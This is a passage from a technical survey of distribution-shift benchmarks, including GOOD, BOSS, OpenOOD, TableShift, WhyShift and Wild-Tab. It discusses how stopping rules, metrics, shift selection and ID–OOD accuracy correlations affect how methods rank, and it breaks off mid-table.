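The rule for deciding when to stop training mattered more than the choice between these algorithms. On six datasets, Yang and colleagues compared several rules with an oracle that picks the model with the best worst-group accuracy on the test data. Compared with the oracle, stopping at the best overall validation accuracy lowered worst-group accuracy by 15.0 points on average, and by 30.9 on CheXpert. Stopping at the best accuracy on the worst class lowered it by only 1.8 points and required no attribute labels. The difference between the two rules, 13.2 points, is about twice DFR's average lead over ordinary training. A comparison that used a different rule for each method could therefore easily rank the wrong method first.

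Attribute labels can also change how methods rank. Yang and colleagues found that having these labels during training greatly helped methods such as group DRO, which use them to form subgroups, but did not help ordinary training.

The choice of metric can reverse a ranking of models. Besides worst-group accuracy, Yang and colleagues measured worst-case precision. Precision is how often a model is right when it predicts a given label, and worst-case precision is the lowest value for any label. On the representative datasets they plotted, models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision. A hospital might accept more false alarms to miss fewer sick patients, but it would have to decide this before it could say which model was best.

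### Graphs and text

In *GOOD*, Gui, Li and colleagues (2022) built covariate and concept splits from the same property of the same data. The data are graphs, such as molecules with atoms as nodes and chemical bonds as links. For a covariate split by size, they sorted the molecules by number of atoms and put different sizes in training and test. For a concept split, they selected molecules so that size predicted the label in training but had a different relation to it in the test. They made 51 splits of 11 datasets, including versions without a shift, and tested 10 methods, including DIR, which tries to isolate the part of a graph that determines its label. On the task of predicting whether a molecule inhibits HIV, DIR came first in the concept split by size, with 72.6 against 63.3 for ordinary training, and last of eight methods in the covariate split, with 57.1 against 59.9. The methods'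 rankings on these two splits have a rank correlation of -0.21, computed from the published scores. Gui and colleagues acknowledge that their concept splits also change the inputs, so the two shifts are not fully separated. *Evaluating Robustness and Uncertainty of Graph Models Under Structural Distributional Shifts* (2023) adds that researchers can create such shifts properly only with synthetic graphs or added artificial features, and otherwise have to screen the existing features for suitable ones.

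*Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduces BOSS, a text benchmark of five tasks, each with one training dataset and three out-of-distribution (OOD) test sets. The test sets had to come from different sources and differ in meaning from the training texts, and Yuan and colleagues then preferred those on which a trained model did worst. For sentiment analysis, a model trained on Amazon reviews scored 90.9% on Amazon reviews, 92.7% on IMDb film reviews, 75.2% on another set of film reviews, 49.9% on tweets and 47.4% on a set that includes sentences people wrote to mislead a model. The last three became the test sets. Like the choice of dates in Wild-Time, this rule should exaggerate the typical drop and, if anything, count against ordinary training. Even so, ordinary training held up well against five specialized methods, of which only FreeLB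 helped on more than half the datasets. The order changed even within one task, as an ensemble beat ordinary training by 5.1 points on the tweets but lost to it by 5.6 on the set with misleading sentences. Yuan and colleagues also tested large language models, but warn that the test texts may have been in their pretraining data.

### Recognizing unknown classes

In all the benchmarks above, the right answer is among the labels the model was trained on. In practice, a customer may put gloves on the scale, and a checkout camera trained only on fruit and vegetables should report that it doesn't recognize them. Researchers call this OOD detection. "OOD" has a narrower meaning here than elsewhere. It refers only to inputs whose class was absent from training, so a lemon photographed in bad light in a new shop still counts as in-distribution.

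OpenOOD, a benchmark for detecting unknown images, first appeared in 2022, and Zhang, Yang and colleagues enlarged it in *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023). A detector scores how unfamiliar each image looks and flags the image if the score exceeds a threshold. The main measure is AUROC, for which guessing gives 0.5. It is the same quantity as the AUC in the Wild-Time mortality task, except that the positive cases are unknown images instead of patients who died.

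The benchmark divides unknown images into near-OOD and far-OOD sets. When the known classes are the ten in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos of animals and vehicles, photos of other objects are near-OOD and handwritten digits are far-OOD. Closeness in meaning is hard to define for ImageNet's thousand varied classes, so Zhang and colleagues grouped the unknown images for ImageNet by how hard they were for existing detectors to identify.

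OpenOOD v1.5 tested nearly 40 methods on ImageNet and found that none was consistently best across datasets. It also included a "full-spectrum" test, in which some images of known classes have a covariate shift, such as a blurry photo of a dog. All current methods did much worse on this test. A detector can do well in the standard test by flagging anything unusual, but if it was trained to recognise lemons in one shop, it might reject half of them in another because they look different there.

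Benchmarks for detecting unknown classes depend on models not having trained on those classes. In the first version of OpenOOD, some of the unknown classes in the test set also appeared in the extra "unknown" images that certain methods train on. Zhang and colleagues point out that this turned detection into ordinary classification for those methods, and they removed the overlap in version 1.5.

*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, July 2026) describes the opposite kind of mistake, which made detectors look worse than they were. Balachandran tested a detector on the Tobacco collection of scanned documents, with memos as the near-OOD class, and got an AUROC of 0.326. A score far below 0.5 means that the detector ranks the unknown documents as more familiar than the known ones. That ranking was correct here because the model had trained on memos, and the detector's reference set of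 familiar documents contained the same memos. After Balachandran removed memos from the training data and retrained the model, the detector scored 0.911.

The error also distorted the comparison between detectors. These are their AUROC scores on the memos:

| Detector | Memos in training | Memos removed |
|---|---|---|
| Response to switching off parts of the network | 0.326 | 0.911 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.555 | 0.937 |
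| Distance to nearest neighbors | 0.634 | 0.924 |

Removing the memos from the training data narrowed the gap between the best and worst detectors from 31 points to less than 3. Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a document lies from the average familiar one, moved from second place to first.

Balachandran also devised a test for such leaks. It flags a class that a classifier with access to the labels can separate almost perfectly but no detector can pick out well. The test caught 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and raised one false alarm in 32 clean cases. Among 24 standard pairs of known and unknown datasets, it flagged only one, which Balachandran attributes to the difficulty of the pair rather than to a leak. The mistake therefore does not seem widespread in standard benchmarks, although this evidence comes from a single independent researcher. The faulty split came from Balachandran's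 own earlier audit, which had reported the poor scores, whereas the paper that introduced this kind of detector had kept its unknown class out of training.

### How often the combinations occur in use

Controlling the combinations lets researchers learn why a ranking changes. GOOD keeps the property and the source of the data the same while changing the type of shift, so it can show that DIR's success depends on that type. Testing on a held-out hospital rarely allows such a conclusion. However, users still have difficulty knowing which ranking applies to them.

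Suppose method A is right on 97% of common combinations and 60% of rare ones, while method B is right on 92% and 85%. If rare combinations make up a share r of the cases in use, the overall accuracies in percent are

A: 97(1 - r) + 60r = 97 - 37r

B: 92(1 - r) + 85r = 92 - 7r.

Method A makes fewer errors overall as long as r, the share of rare combinations, is below 1/6. If that share is 1.2%, as for the smallest subgroup in the Waterbirds training set, A scores 96.6% and B 91.9%. On a test set with equal numbers of common and rare combinations, B scores 10 points higher than A.

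The value of r can't be estimated from the number of NICO++ photos in each context, because those numbers reflect search results and the team's targets. The random and compositional tests use 50 photos per category from each test context, regardless of how often users would see that context. Ranking by worst-group accuracy puts B first whatever the value of r. That is the right order for a user who must meet a minimum standard for every subgroup, but not necessarily for one who wants the fewest errors.

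Worst-group accuracy can also be based on very few examples. On NICO++, CRT scored 33.3% and a simple reweighting method scored 25.0%, both with a standard deviation of zero over three runs. Such simple fractions suggest that the worst subgroups contained only a few test photos.

Benchmarks of this kind also rank methods differently. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, compared the scores that Yang and colleagues had published for different datasets. They found that scores on Waterbirds and NICO++ were negatively correlated. DFR, the best method on Waterbirds, was second worst on NICO++.

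That reversal depends on the setting. In the results above without attribute labels, DFR comes first on both datasets. Bell and colleagues must have used a different setting, since their average score on NICO++ is 37.8%, almost as high as DFR's winning 38.0%. But even without attribute labels, the rank correlation between the two datasets across the 17 methods in the published results is about zero (-0.03), so the order below first place doesn't carry over.

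Bell and colleagues suggest that the two datasets measure different things. To check this, they trained one model in the ordinary way and another with more weight on rare subgroups, then compared the probabilities that the two assign to the correct labels in the worst test subgroup. The logarithm of the ratio of these probabilities, which they call K, is high when a spurious correlation is the main difficulty. K is 1.32 for Waterbirds and -0.47 for NICO++, which fits Yang and colleagues' finding that spurious correlation is not among the shifts in NICO++.

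They argue that a benchmark should agree most with others that have a similar K, produce unequal subgroup scores under ordinary training, and distinguish between the methods. ImageNetBG failed all three tests, and MultiNLI failed the first. They advise users to calculate K for their own data and follow the ranking from the benchmark with the closest value. This requires subgroup labels, but a user who has them can also count how often each combination occurs and weight the benchmark's subgroup scores to match.

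## Tabular benchmarks and what changes between training and test data

In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) expect concept (Y|X) shift to be more common in tabular data (data in rows and columns) than in images or text, because tables often leave out causes of the outcome. A row of census data, for example, omits much of what determines someone's income, such as local wages. If one of these missing causes differs between two places, people with identical rows will tend to have different incomes, which is concept shift. This should be less common with images, since a photo of a lemon, for instance, contains nearly everything a person needs to name it.

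The WhyShift benchmark measures what changes between training and test data in tabular datasets. TableShift, another benchmark from 2023, uses some of the same data, from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey. In TableShift, the largest drops in accuracy were associated with changes in how often each label occurs.

### TableShift

Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, assembled 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks from public data on health, finance, education, public policy and voting. Each task holds out part of the data, such as certain schools or a region. These are eight of the tasks, with the shift gap of the best tuned tree model in percentage points:

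| Prediction | Basis of the split | Shift gap |
|---|---|---|
| Student answers the next question correctly | School | -34.5 |
| Borrower repays a home equity loan | Estimated risk level | -22.6 |
| Low-income person has public health insurance | Disability status | -14.5 |
| College has a low completion rate | Type of institution | -11.2 |
| Diabetic patient returns to the hospital within 30 days | Source of admission | -5.9 |
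| Person has diabetes | Race | -4.5 |
| Person voted for president | Region | -2.6 |
| Worker earns $56,000 or more | Region | -1.3 |

Gardner and colleagues compared 19 methods. The baselines include XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost, which are versions of gradient-boosted trees. These models add up many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. The other methods include neural networks designed for tables and methods that aim at robustness, such as group DRO, IRM and CORAL. For each method, the team ran 100 trials with different hyperparameters and kept the model that did best on validation data from the training domains.

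No method consistently beat the three tree baselines. *Subgroup Robustness Grows on Trees* (2022), by the same researchers, had already compared more than 340,000 model configurations on eight datasets and found that tree models did well on subgroups of tabular data.

Some of the robust methods had smaller shift gaps, but mainly because they were less accurate in-distribution. Suppose one method scores 85% in-distribution and 76% out-of-distribution, and another scores 80% and 75%. Ranking by gap would favor the second method, which drops 5 points rather than 9, even though the first is more accurate on both test sets.

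### Selecting tasks by their gap

Gardner and colleagues included a task only if well-tuned baselines showed a statistically significant shift gap. The baseline does worse on the held-out data in all 15 tasks, by an average of 8.4 points and a median of 5.1. Neither figure estimates the gap from a typical shift, because the benchmark excludes tasks with no detectable gap. Adding 15 tasks with no gap would have lowered the average to 4.2 points.

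The rule also depends on how precisely the test data measure the gap. Income by region passes with a loss of only 1.3 points because the standard error is 0.2. Voting loses 2.6 points, but its standard error is 1.6, so the loss is not significant at the usual 5% level and the published figures for that task don't quite match the rule.

Like the choice of dates in Wild-Time, the rule should put the baselines at a disadvantage when methods are compared. The finding that they were still competitive is therefore more convincing.

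### Correlations that pool the tasks

Across all tasks and methods, ID and OOD accuracy have a correlation of 0.81. When Gardner and colleagues predicted OOD accuracy from both ID accuracy and the size of the label shift, they explained about 99% of the variance (the paper gives an R² of 0.993 in one part and 0.996 in another). The four tasks with the largest label shifts also have the largest losses, and are the first four in the table above.

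Both figures pool the tasks, so they help little in choosing a method for any one of them. Suppose two models are tested on three tasks, and their average scores on these tasks are about 60%, 75% and 90% in-distribution and 5 points lower under shift. On every task, model A scores a point higher than model B in-distribution and a point lower under shift. Choosing the model with the higher in-distribution score would be wrong every time, yet the pooled correlation is above 0.99 because scores differ much more between tasks than between models.

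Adding label shift to the prediction doesn't solve this problem, because all methods tested on a task face the same label shift. Within a task, the prediction therefore ranks methods exactly as ID accuracy does. A lender could use it to estimate how much accuracy will fall when the share of borrowers who repay changes, but would still need another way to choose a training method. Methods designed to handle label shift did not remove the gaps in TableShift and often reduced both ID and OOD accuracy.

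### How WhyShift divides a drop in accuracy

WhyShift uses three census tasks (predicting income, public health insurance coverage, and whether someone has changed address in the past year) and two traffic tasks (predicting the severity of an accident and the length of a taxi ride). A model is usually trained on data from one state, city or year (the source) and tested on data from another (the target).

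To find out why accuracy drops, Liu and colleagues used a method from *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and colleagues, 2023). The method compares the source and target for similar people. In a simplified, invented example, a model predicts income in two states from one feature, whether a person has a degree.

| | With a degree | Without a degree |
|---|---|---|
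| Share of people in the source | 80% | 20% |
| Share of people in the target | 20% | 80% |
| Share of people in the shared mix | 50% | 50% |
| Model's accuracy in the source | 90% | 80% |
| Model's accuracy in the target | 80% | 70% |

The model scores 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 80 = 88% in the source and 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 70 = 72% in the target, a drop of 16 points. Some of this drop occurs because the target has more people without degrees, who are harder to predict. The rest occurs because the model does worse on people with the same education. The method separates the two by means of a shared mix of people, which gives weight only to those who occur in both states. If p(x) and q(x) are the shares of people with features x in the source and target, their share in the shared mix is proportional to

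p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)).

Here that formula gives equal weight to people with and without degrees. The calculation then moves from 88% to 72% in three steps:

- Keep the source accuracies but change from the source mix to the shared mix. The score falls from 88% to 85%, and these 3 points are due to X.
- Keep the shared mix but change from the source accuracies to the target accuracies. The score falls from 85% to 75%, and these 10 points are due to Y|X.
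- Keep the target accuracies but change from the shared mix to the target mix. The score falls from 75% to 72%, and these 3 points are due to X.

In total, X accounts for 6 points and Y|X for 10, or 62.5% of the drop. In general, if a_P(x) and a_Q(x) are the model's accuracies on people with features x in the source P and the target Q, and S is the shared mix, then

drop = (E_P[a_P] - E_S[a_P]) + (E_S[a_P] - E_S[a_Q]) + (E_S[a_Q] - E_Q[a_Q]),

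where E_P, E_S and E_Q are averages over the three mixes. The middle term is the part due to Y|X.

Real census rows have too many combinations of features to count, so Liu and colleagues trained a classifier to estimate the probability that a row came from the source rather than the target, and used those probabilities to weight the rows toward the shared mix. Cai and colleagues found that other reasonable formulas for the shared mix led to similar conclusions.

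The method needs labeled data from the target, which a user may not have before deployment. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) presents a method that uses labels only from the source to estimate performance in the target, and tries to identify the features responsible for the change. The tests include census data from different states and years, as well as 292 shifts made by splitting other datasets on one feature at a time. Labels are needed to learn how Y depends on X in the target, so any method that works without them has to make assumptions about that relation.

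### How much of the drop is due to Y|X

The main analysis in WhyShift covers 169 pairs of source and target. Among the pairs where accuracy fell by more than 8 points, Y|X accounted for more than half of the drop in 87.2%. (The paper's introduction gives 80% for what appears to be the same finding.)

Concept shift, a change in Y|X, is the larger cause of most serious losses in these data, but fewer than half of the train-test pairs have a serious loss. The full benchmark has twelve settings that each train on one state's census data and test on 50 other places, which makes 600 pairs. The published counts add up to 283 pairs that lost more than 5 points, and Y|X was the larger cause in 255 of those. Models trained on Californian incomes lost more than 5 points in only 14 of the 50 other places.

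In the accident data, X shifts were the larger cause of most of the serious losses for models trained in Florida (5 of 7) and Minnesota (8 of 11). These results are exceptions to Liu and colleagues' claim that X shifts are prominent only over time.

For closer study, they picked seven pairs that cover a wide range of Y|X shares. Six occurred naturally. For the other, they drew most of the training data from younger Californians and most of the test data from older ones. The drops in this table are for XGBoost, and R² shows how closely OOD accuracy follows a straight line in ID accuracy over all the configurations tested on that pair:

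| Task | Source and target | Drop in points | Share due to Y|X | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Change of address | Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Taxi ride | New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Health insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Accident severity | California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
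| Health insurance | New York, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income | Younger to older Californians | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

Liu and colleagues traced much of the performance drop in Puerto Rico to a missing column. They found that the relation between features and income differed most for educated people in fields such as management, finance and education. These jobs require communication, and most people in Puerto Rico speak Spanish, so the team added each person's English proficiency from the survey. The drop shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1. The same column made no significant difference for models tested in South Dakota. In Puerto Rico, adding it helped far more than any training method the team tried, but they had to know something about Puerto Rico to find it.

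### Method rankings in WhyShift

Liu and colleagues tested 22 methods with more than 86,000 configurations. The methods include ordinary models, tree models, and five DRO methods that use neural networks. The DRO methods, one of which is group DRO, minimize the worst error over distributions close to the training data. Eleven more methods use XGBoost as the underlying model and rebalance the training data or add fairness constraints.

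The ranking of methods changed from one pair to another. All 14 tree-based methods beat all eight others in Louisiana but lost to all eight in Hawaii. The rank correlation between the two pairs, computed from the published average scores, is -0.60. Y|X shift was the larger cause of the drop in both pairs, so knowing this would not have helped a user choose between methods.

The Hawaiian result may be partly due to measuring performance by accuracy. The DRO methods scored between 78.3% and 78.6% there, higher than in Mississippi, and their accuracy hardly varied across the ten models behind each average. This would happen if the models nearly always predicted the more common answer.

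Two comparisons keep the prediction task the same and change the shift. For health insurance, the rank correlation of methods between the Nebraska to Louisiana shift and the 2010 to 2017 shift is 0.84, although Y|X accounts for 62% of the performance drop in one shift and 13% in the other. For income, the correlation between Puerto Rico and older Californians is only 0.21. The best method in Puerto Rico, which adjusts XGBoost's decisions to meet a fairness criterion, is second to last for older Californians. Liu and colleagues attribute the unstable rankings to the type of shift, but the prediction task seems to matter as well. Many of the methods are variants of XGBoost and tend to rise and fall together, so they provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated methods would.

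The paper was revised in August 2025 and retitled *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023). It now covers eight datasets, 172 pairs, 45 methods and 90,000 configurations. Y|X shifts are still the most common type, and robust methods do no better than ordinary ones. Wang and colleagues also examined why DRO disappoints, and found that the underlying model and the choice of hyperparameters affected its performance more than how it defines the nearby distributions or how far those distributions can be from the training data. A comparison between DRO on a neural network and XGBoost on its own may therefore measure mainly the difference between neural networks and trees.

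### Whether the two benchmarks conflict

TableShift links large drops to label shift and WhyShift links them to Y|X shift, but these are often the same change described in two ways. In the census income data, 41% of people in California earn more than $50,000, compared with 11% in Puerto Rico, so the odds of a high income are 0.70 in California and 0.12 in Puerto Rico. If P(X|Y) were the same in both places, this would be pure label shift, and by Bayes' theorem the odds for every row would fall by the same factor as the overall odds. Someone with a 50% chance of a high income in California would have a 15% chance in Puerto Rico. That is a large change in P(Y|X), and WhyShift's method has no separate category for label shift.

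The benchmarks' correlations are also compatible. TableShift's correlation of 0.81 is calculated across many tasks, while each R² in WhyShift is for a single source-target pair. Easy tasks can stay easy under shift even when the ranking of methods changes within each task.

Researchers disagree about what causes the losses in TableShift that label shift does not explain. Gardner and colleagues suggest that covariate shift may cause them, because changes in the models' predictions correlated at 0.99 with changes in the inputs. They call this finding exploratory, and it is weak evidence because a trained model computes its predictions from the inputs alone. Its predictions can therefore change only if the inputs change, whatever happens to P(Y|X).

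The two benchmarks also differ in what they hold out. In TableShift's income task, performance drops 1.3 points across regions that each combine several states. The drop for the WhyShift pair is 10.3 points because Liu and colleagues deliberately chose an extreme case. Neither figure measures the average drop from moving to another state.

### Every pair of states

In *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) used every ordered source-target pair of 51 states or territories, rather than selecting pairs, for each of the three census tasks from WhyShift. This gave 3 × 51 × 50 = 7,650 shifts, on which they tested 22 algorithms with 261,000 configurations.

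Their own method writes each row as sentences of the form "The [feature name] is [value]". A language model converts the sentences into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a small neural network makes the prediction from it. They hope the language model's general knowledge will make up for some of the missing columns.

Zeng and colleagues counted how often each method came first, leaving out pairs where the top two methods were within one percentage point. Compared with methods that use the ordinary table, theirs came first in 85% of the remaining pairs for income, 78% for change of address and 45% for health insurance. These figures are for models that had not trained on any target data, but the team used 32 labeled target rows to choose the hyperparameters. A user without such rows could not do this, which is also why Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz rejected DomainBed's oracle rule as a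 benchmark.

When the team also trained the network further on 32 labeled target rows, the shares rose to 86%, 86% and 56%. For health insurance, this extra training raised performance by an average of 1.2 points across all 2,550 pairs and 5.4 points across the 500 worst, so the other 2,050 gained only about 0.2 points on average. A benchmark of the 500 worst pairs would have accurately shown the effect of this training under a severe shift, but would have overstated the average benefit across all pairs more than fourfold.

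Although the set of pairs is exhaustive, it is not a random sample of real deployments. All 7,650 shifts come from one survey and three prediction tasks, and a move from Wyoming to Vermont has the same weight as one from Texas to California.

### Wild-Tab

*Wild-Tab* (Kolesnikov, 2023) extended the comparison to tasks that predict a quantity rather than a yes or no. It has two versions of the ship-power data that Malinin and colleagues used, one real and one simulated with a physics model, and a weather dataset from the same collection. Under ordinary training, the typical error under shift was 58.3% higher on the real ship data, 6.6% higher on the simulated data and 28.6% higher on the weather data. None of nine specialized methods clearly beat ordinary training. IB-IRM, a variant of IRM, had the lowest error on the real ship data, at 1,531 kilowatts against 1,576, but the highest on the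 simulated data, at 1,136 against 932. Even error on validation data with a shift of their own was a poor guide to error on the shifted test data. On the real ship data, the rank correlation between the two errors, computed from the published scores of the ten methods, is about 0.2.

### How the benchmarks chose their shifts

The last column of this table shows whether a benchmark's builders chose its test data because models performed poorly on it. This tends to exaggerate the average drop in performance, and it can favor methods that help mainly under severe shifts.

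| Benchmark | Source of the shift | Selection rule | Test sets chosen because models fail on them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wild-Time | Later years | Gradual change, a substantial drop, and the cutoff date with the largest gap | Yes |
| Shifts 2.0 | Other hospitals; wind speed and time at sea | Divisions that create a clear shift | Partly: chosen for a clear shift, without a required drop |
| DrugOOD | Assay, scaffold or size of molecule | Settings that researchers can change | No |
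| NICO++ | New or recombined photo contexts | Large changes in the images with little concept shift | No |
| SubpopBench | Rare or missing combinations of label and attribute | Existing datasets that cover four types of shift | No |
| GOOD | Properties of graphs, such as size | Covariate and concept splits based on the same property | No |
| BOSS | Texts from other sources | Different source and meaning, then the lowest scores | Yes |
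| OpenOOD v1.5 | Classes absent from training | Near and far sets of unknown images | Partly: difficulty decides the grouping for ImageNet |
| TableShift | Schools, regions, kinds of people and others | Public data with a significant gap for tuned baselines | Yes |
| WhyShift | States, cities, years and age groups | Seven main pairs with a wide range of Y|X shares | Partly: the main figure for Y|X covers only large drops |
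| State pairs of Zeng and colleagues | States | Every ordered pair | No |
| Wild-Tab | Wind speed, climate and time | Datasets and splitting procedure taken from Shifts | No further selection |

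## Does accuracy on familiar data predict accuracy under shift?

All the benchmarks so far needed test data that differed from the training data. Such data would be largely unnecessary for ranking methods if a model's ID accuracy already determined its OOD accuracy. To test this, researchers train many models on the same data and plot their ID and OOD accuracies against each other. Each plot covers a single task and a single shift, unlike TableShift's pooled correlation, so it can show whether ID accuracy ranks competing models in the same order as OOD accuracy.

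### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, did this with more than 3,000 models, ranging from nearest-neighbor classifiers to large image networks. On many datasets the points fell close to a straight line once both accuracies were rescaled:

Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) ≈ a × Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + b.

Φ⁻¹ is the probit transform, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. It converts a share into the point on a standard normal curve that has that share of the curve below it, so 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.28 and 99% becomes 2.33. The numbers a and b are the slope and intercept of the line, and R² measures how closely the models follow it:

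| Training data | Test data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, new photos collected in much the same way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, photos of the same classes from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | The original test photos with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, a newly collected test set | 219 | 0.996 |
| FMoW | Later satellite images, scored on the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
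| iWildCam, models pretrained on ImageNet | New cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam, models trained from scratch | New cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

For CIFAR-10.2, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, fit a line relating probit-transformed ID and OOD accuracy, with a slope of 0.768 and an intercept of -0.287. An ID accuracy of 90% has a probit value of 1.28, so the line gives 0.768 × 1.28 - 0.287 = 0.70, or an OOD accuracy of 76%. For 95% ID accuracy, it gives 84%. In this range, a five-point difference in ID accuracy corresponds to a difference of about eight points in OOD accuracy.

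Miller and colleagues also varied the hyperparameters, training length and amount of training data. On CIFAR-10.2 and several other test sets, these changes only moved models along the line.

They also reported exceptions. On Camelyon17, models with 95% ID accuracy had OOD accuracies from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95%. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove this variation. R² was 0.44 when they added plain random noise to the CIFAR-10 test photos, and 0.93 when the noise had the same covariance as the photos. One version of iWildCam with a different ID split also had a less regular trend. In the tabular pairs from WhyShift, R² ranged from 0.04 to 0.84.

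### What a tight line leaves for a benchmark to do

If a is positive and every model lies exactly on the line, ranking models by ID accuracy gives the same order as ranking them by OOD accuracy. A user could then rank models on held-out data from the training sources. Miller and colleagues say that someone who finds a line for one shift can reasonably expect one for similar shifts, since models trained on CIFAR-10 follow lines on several different test sets. They do not claim that all shifts have lines.

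Even when models fall close to the line, it may not show which of two similar models will do better under shift. Miller and colleagues conjecture that for shifts such as CIFAR-10.1, ImageNet-V2 and FMoW, models trained in the ordinary way stay within one percentage point of the OOD accuracy that the line predicts. If they are right, two models with the same ID accuracy could still differ by up to two points under shift, which is more than CORAL's 0.9-point lead over ordinary training in DomainBed. An R² close to 1 is also easier to reach when the models range from very poor to very good, while a user is more likely to be choosing among several good ones.

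The conjecture covers ordinary training, and a robust method is supposed to achieve higher OOD accuracy than the line predicts. Suppose a method raises OOD accuracy on CIFAR-10.2 from 76% to 79%. If it also raises ID accuracy from 90% to 92%, the model has only moved along the line, as it might have with a better network or more data. If ID accuracy stays at 90%, the method has added about three points of OOD accuracy beyond what the line predicts. Miller and colleagues therefore recommend that papers on robust methods report both accuracies and show where the method falls relative to the line.

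But a model can move above the line by getting worse. If the model with 90% ID accuracy answered half the photos at random, it would score about 50% ID and 43% OOD. The line predicts 39% OOD for a model with 50% ID accuracy, so this model would be above the line despite being much worse than the original on both test sets. Some robust methods in TableShift had small shift gaps for a similar reason.

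Training on other data can also move a model off the line. Miller and colleagues tested networks trained on ImageNet on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.2, without training them on CIFAR-10. These networks followed a different line, on which accuracy was still lower on CIFAR-10.2 than on CIFAR-10, but by a smaller margin. This suggests that part of the usual drop comes from training on CIFAR-10 and part from the new photos being harder. Pretrained networks that were trained further on CIFAR-10 returned to the original line.

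### Models that trade one accuracy for the other

In principle, models with higher ID accuracy could have lower accuracy under shift. On Colored MNIST, for example, the color rule has higher ID accuracy than the shape rule but does worse under shift. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can also make the correlation between the two accuracies negative. The practical question is whether this happens on realistic data with models people might use.

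In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) suspected that earlier studies had not found accuracy under shift falling as accuracy on familiar data rose because the models they compared were too similar. They started from ten networks that the makers of Camelyon17 had trained with different random seeds. They retrained only the last layer of each network, using ten seeds and one to ten passes through the data (epochs), which produced 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 ordinary models.

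They then repeated the procedure with a method that forces models to differ. Each run trained 24 last layers side by side, which made 24,000 more models. For each training image, the method measures how sensitive each model's answer is to each feature, and penalizes pairs of models that depend on the same features in the same way. The quantity to minimize is

total loss = classification loss + λ Σ (gᵢ · gⱼ),

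where gᵢ is the list of sensitivities (the gradient) of model i, the sum runs over all training images and all pairs of models, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Teney and colleagues chose 24 models and λ = 10 because these settings gave a wide range of ID accuracies.

Among the ordinary models built on any one network, OOD accuracy tended to fall as ID accuracy rose. The differences in ID accuracy were small, and the pattern was hard to see for some networks. It was obvious among the diverse models, where OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy to a peak, then fell as the models fitted the training hospitals more closely.

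Teney and colleagues also found inverse correlations between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy under shift on four of five other datasets, where they did not use the method designed to produce unusual models. These results therefore avoid the objection that nobody deploys a model from such a method. For these datasets, the researchers used ordinary training, class balancing, two versions of mixup and a correction for label shift, with ten seeds each, and recorded both accuracies after every epoch. The inverse correlations varied in strength, but on Waterbirds and the arXiv task from Wild-Time, the trade-off was clear both between the epochs of a single training run and between methods.

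### How selection by ID accuracy hides the trade-off

An earlier large study by Wenzel and colleagues had reported no trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Teney and colleagues reproduced the pattern behind that conclusion from their own Camelyon17 results by keeping only the ordinary models trained for ten epochs and putting all ten networks on one plot. The downward trends disappeared, leaving a vertical strip of models with nearly the same ID accuracy and very different OOD accuracies.

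The same thing can happen when researchers choose hyperparameters or a stopping point by ID accuracy. Suppose a model scores 94% ID and 80% OOD after two epochs, and 96% ID and 74% OOD after ten. Researchers who validate on the training sources will keep the later version. If they do this for every method, their final plot will contain only models with high ID accuracy and omit the ones with better OOD accuracy. Teney and colleagues cite a benchmark whose makers reported no correlation between ID and OOD accuracy after tuning every method to an ID accuracy of 98% to 99%.

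DomainBed's training-domain validation selects models by their accuracy on familiar data, so it can miss models that would do better under shift. On Colored MNIST, a trade-off between accuracy on the training domains and on the test domain could explain why IRM did so much better when models were selected using the test domain. A ranking based on training-domain validation is still the relevant one for users who will tune their models the same way, but it may not show what the methods could achieve with better tuning.

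Knowing that a trade-off exists is not enough to exploit it. Lower ID accuracy does not by itself improve OOD accuracy, and Teney and colleagues acknowledge that there is no reliable way to identify the models that do well under shift. They recommend measuring performance on several distributions, which is a reason to keep shift benchmarks. They also note that the best published methods for Camelyon17, which build in extra knowledge of the task, exceed both the highest ID and the highest OOD accuracy in their experiments, so the trade-off they found on that dataset is not a fixed property of the task.

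It is unclear how common these inverse correlations are. Teney and colleagues chose datasets that researchers already use to study distribution shift, and they think inverse correlations are more likely when the shift is large. Benchmarks that select for large drops in accuracy may therefore show them more often than ordinary use would.

### Test subsets where the line slopes down

An upward line for a whole test set can also conceal a group of examples on which the better ID models do worse. In a small invented case, three models have ID accuracies of 70%, 80% and 90%, and the OOD test set has six photos:

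| Model's ID accuracy | Photos it gets right | Accuracy on all six | Accuracy on photos 5 and 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 5, 6 | 33% | 100% |
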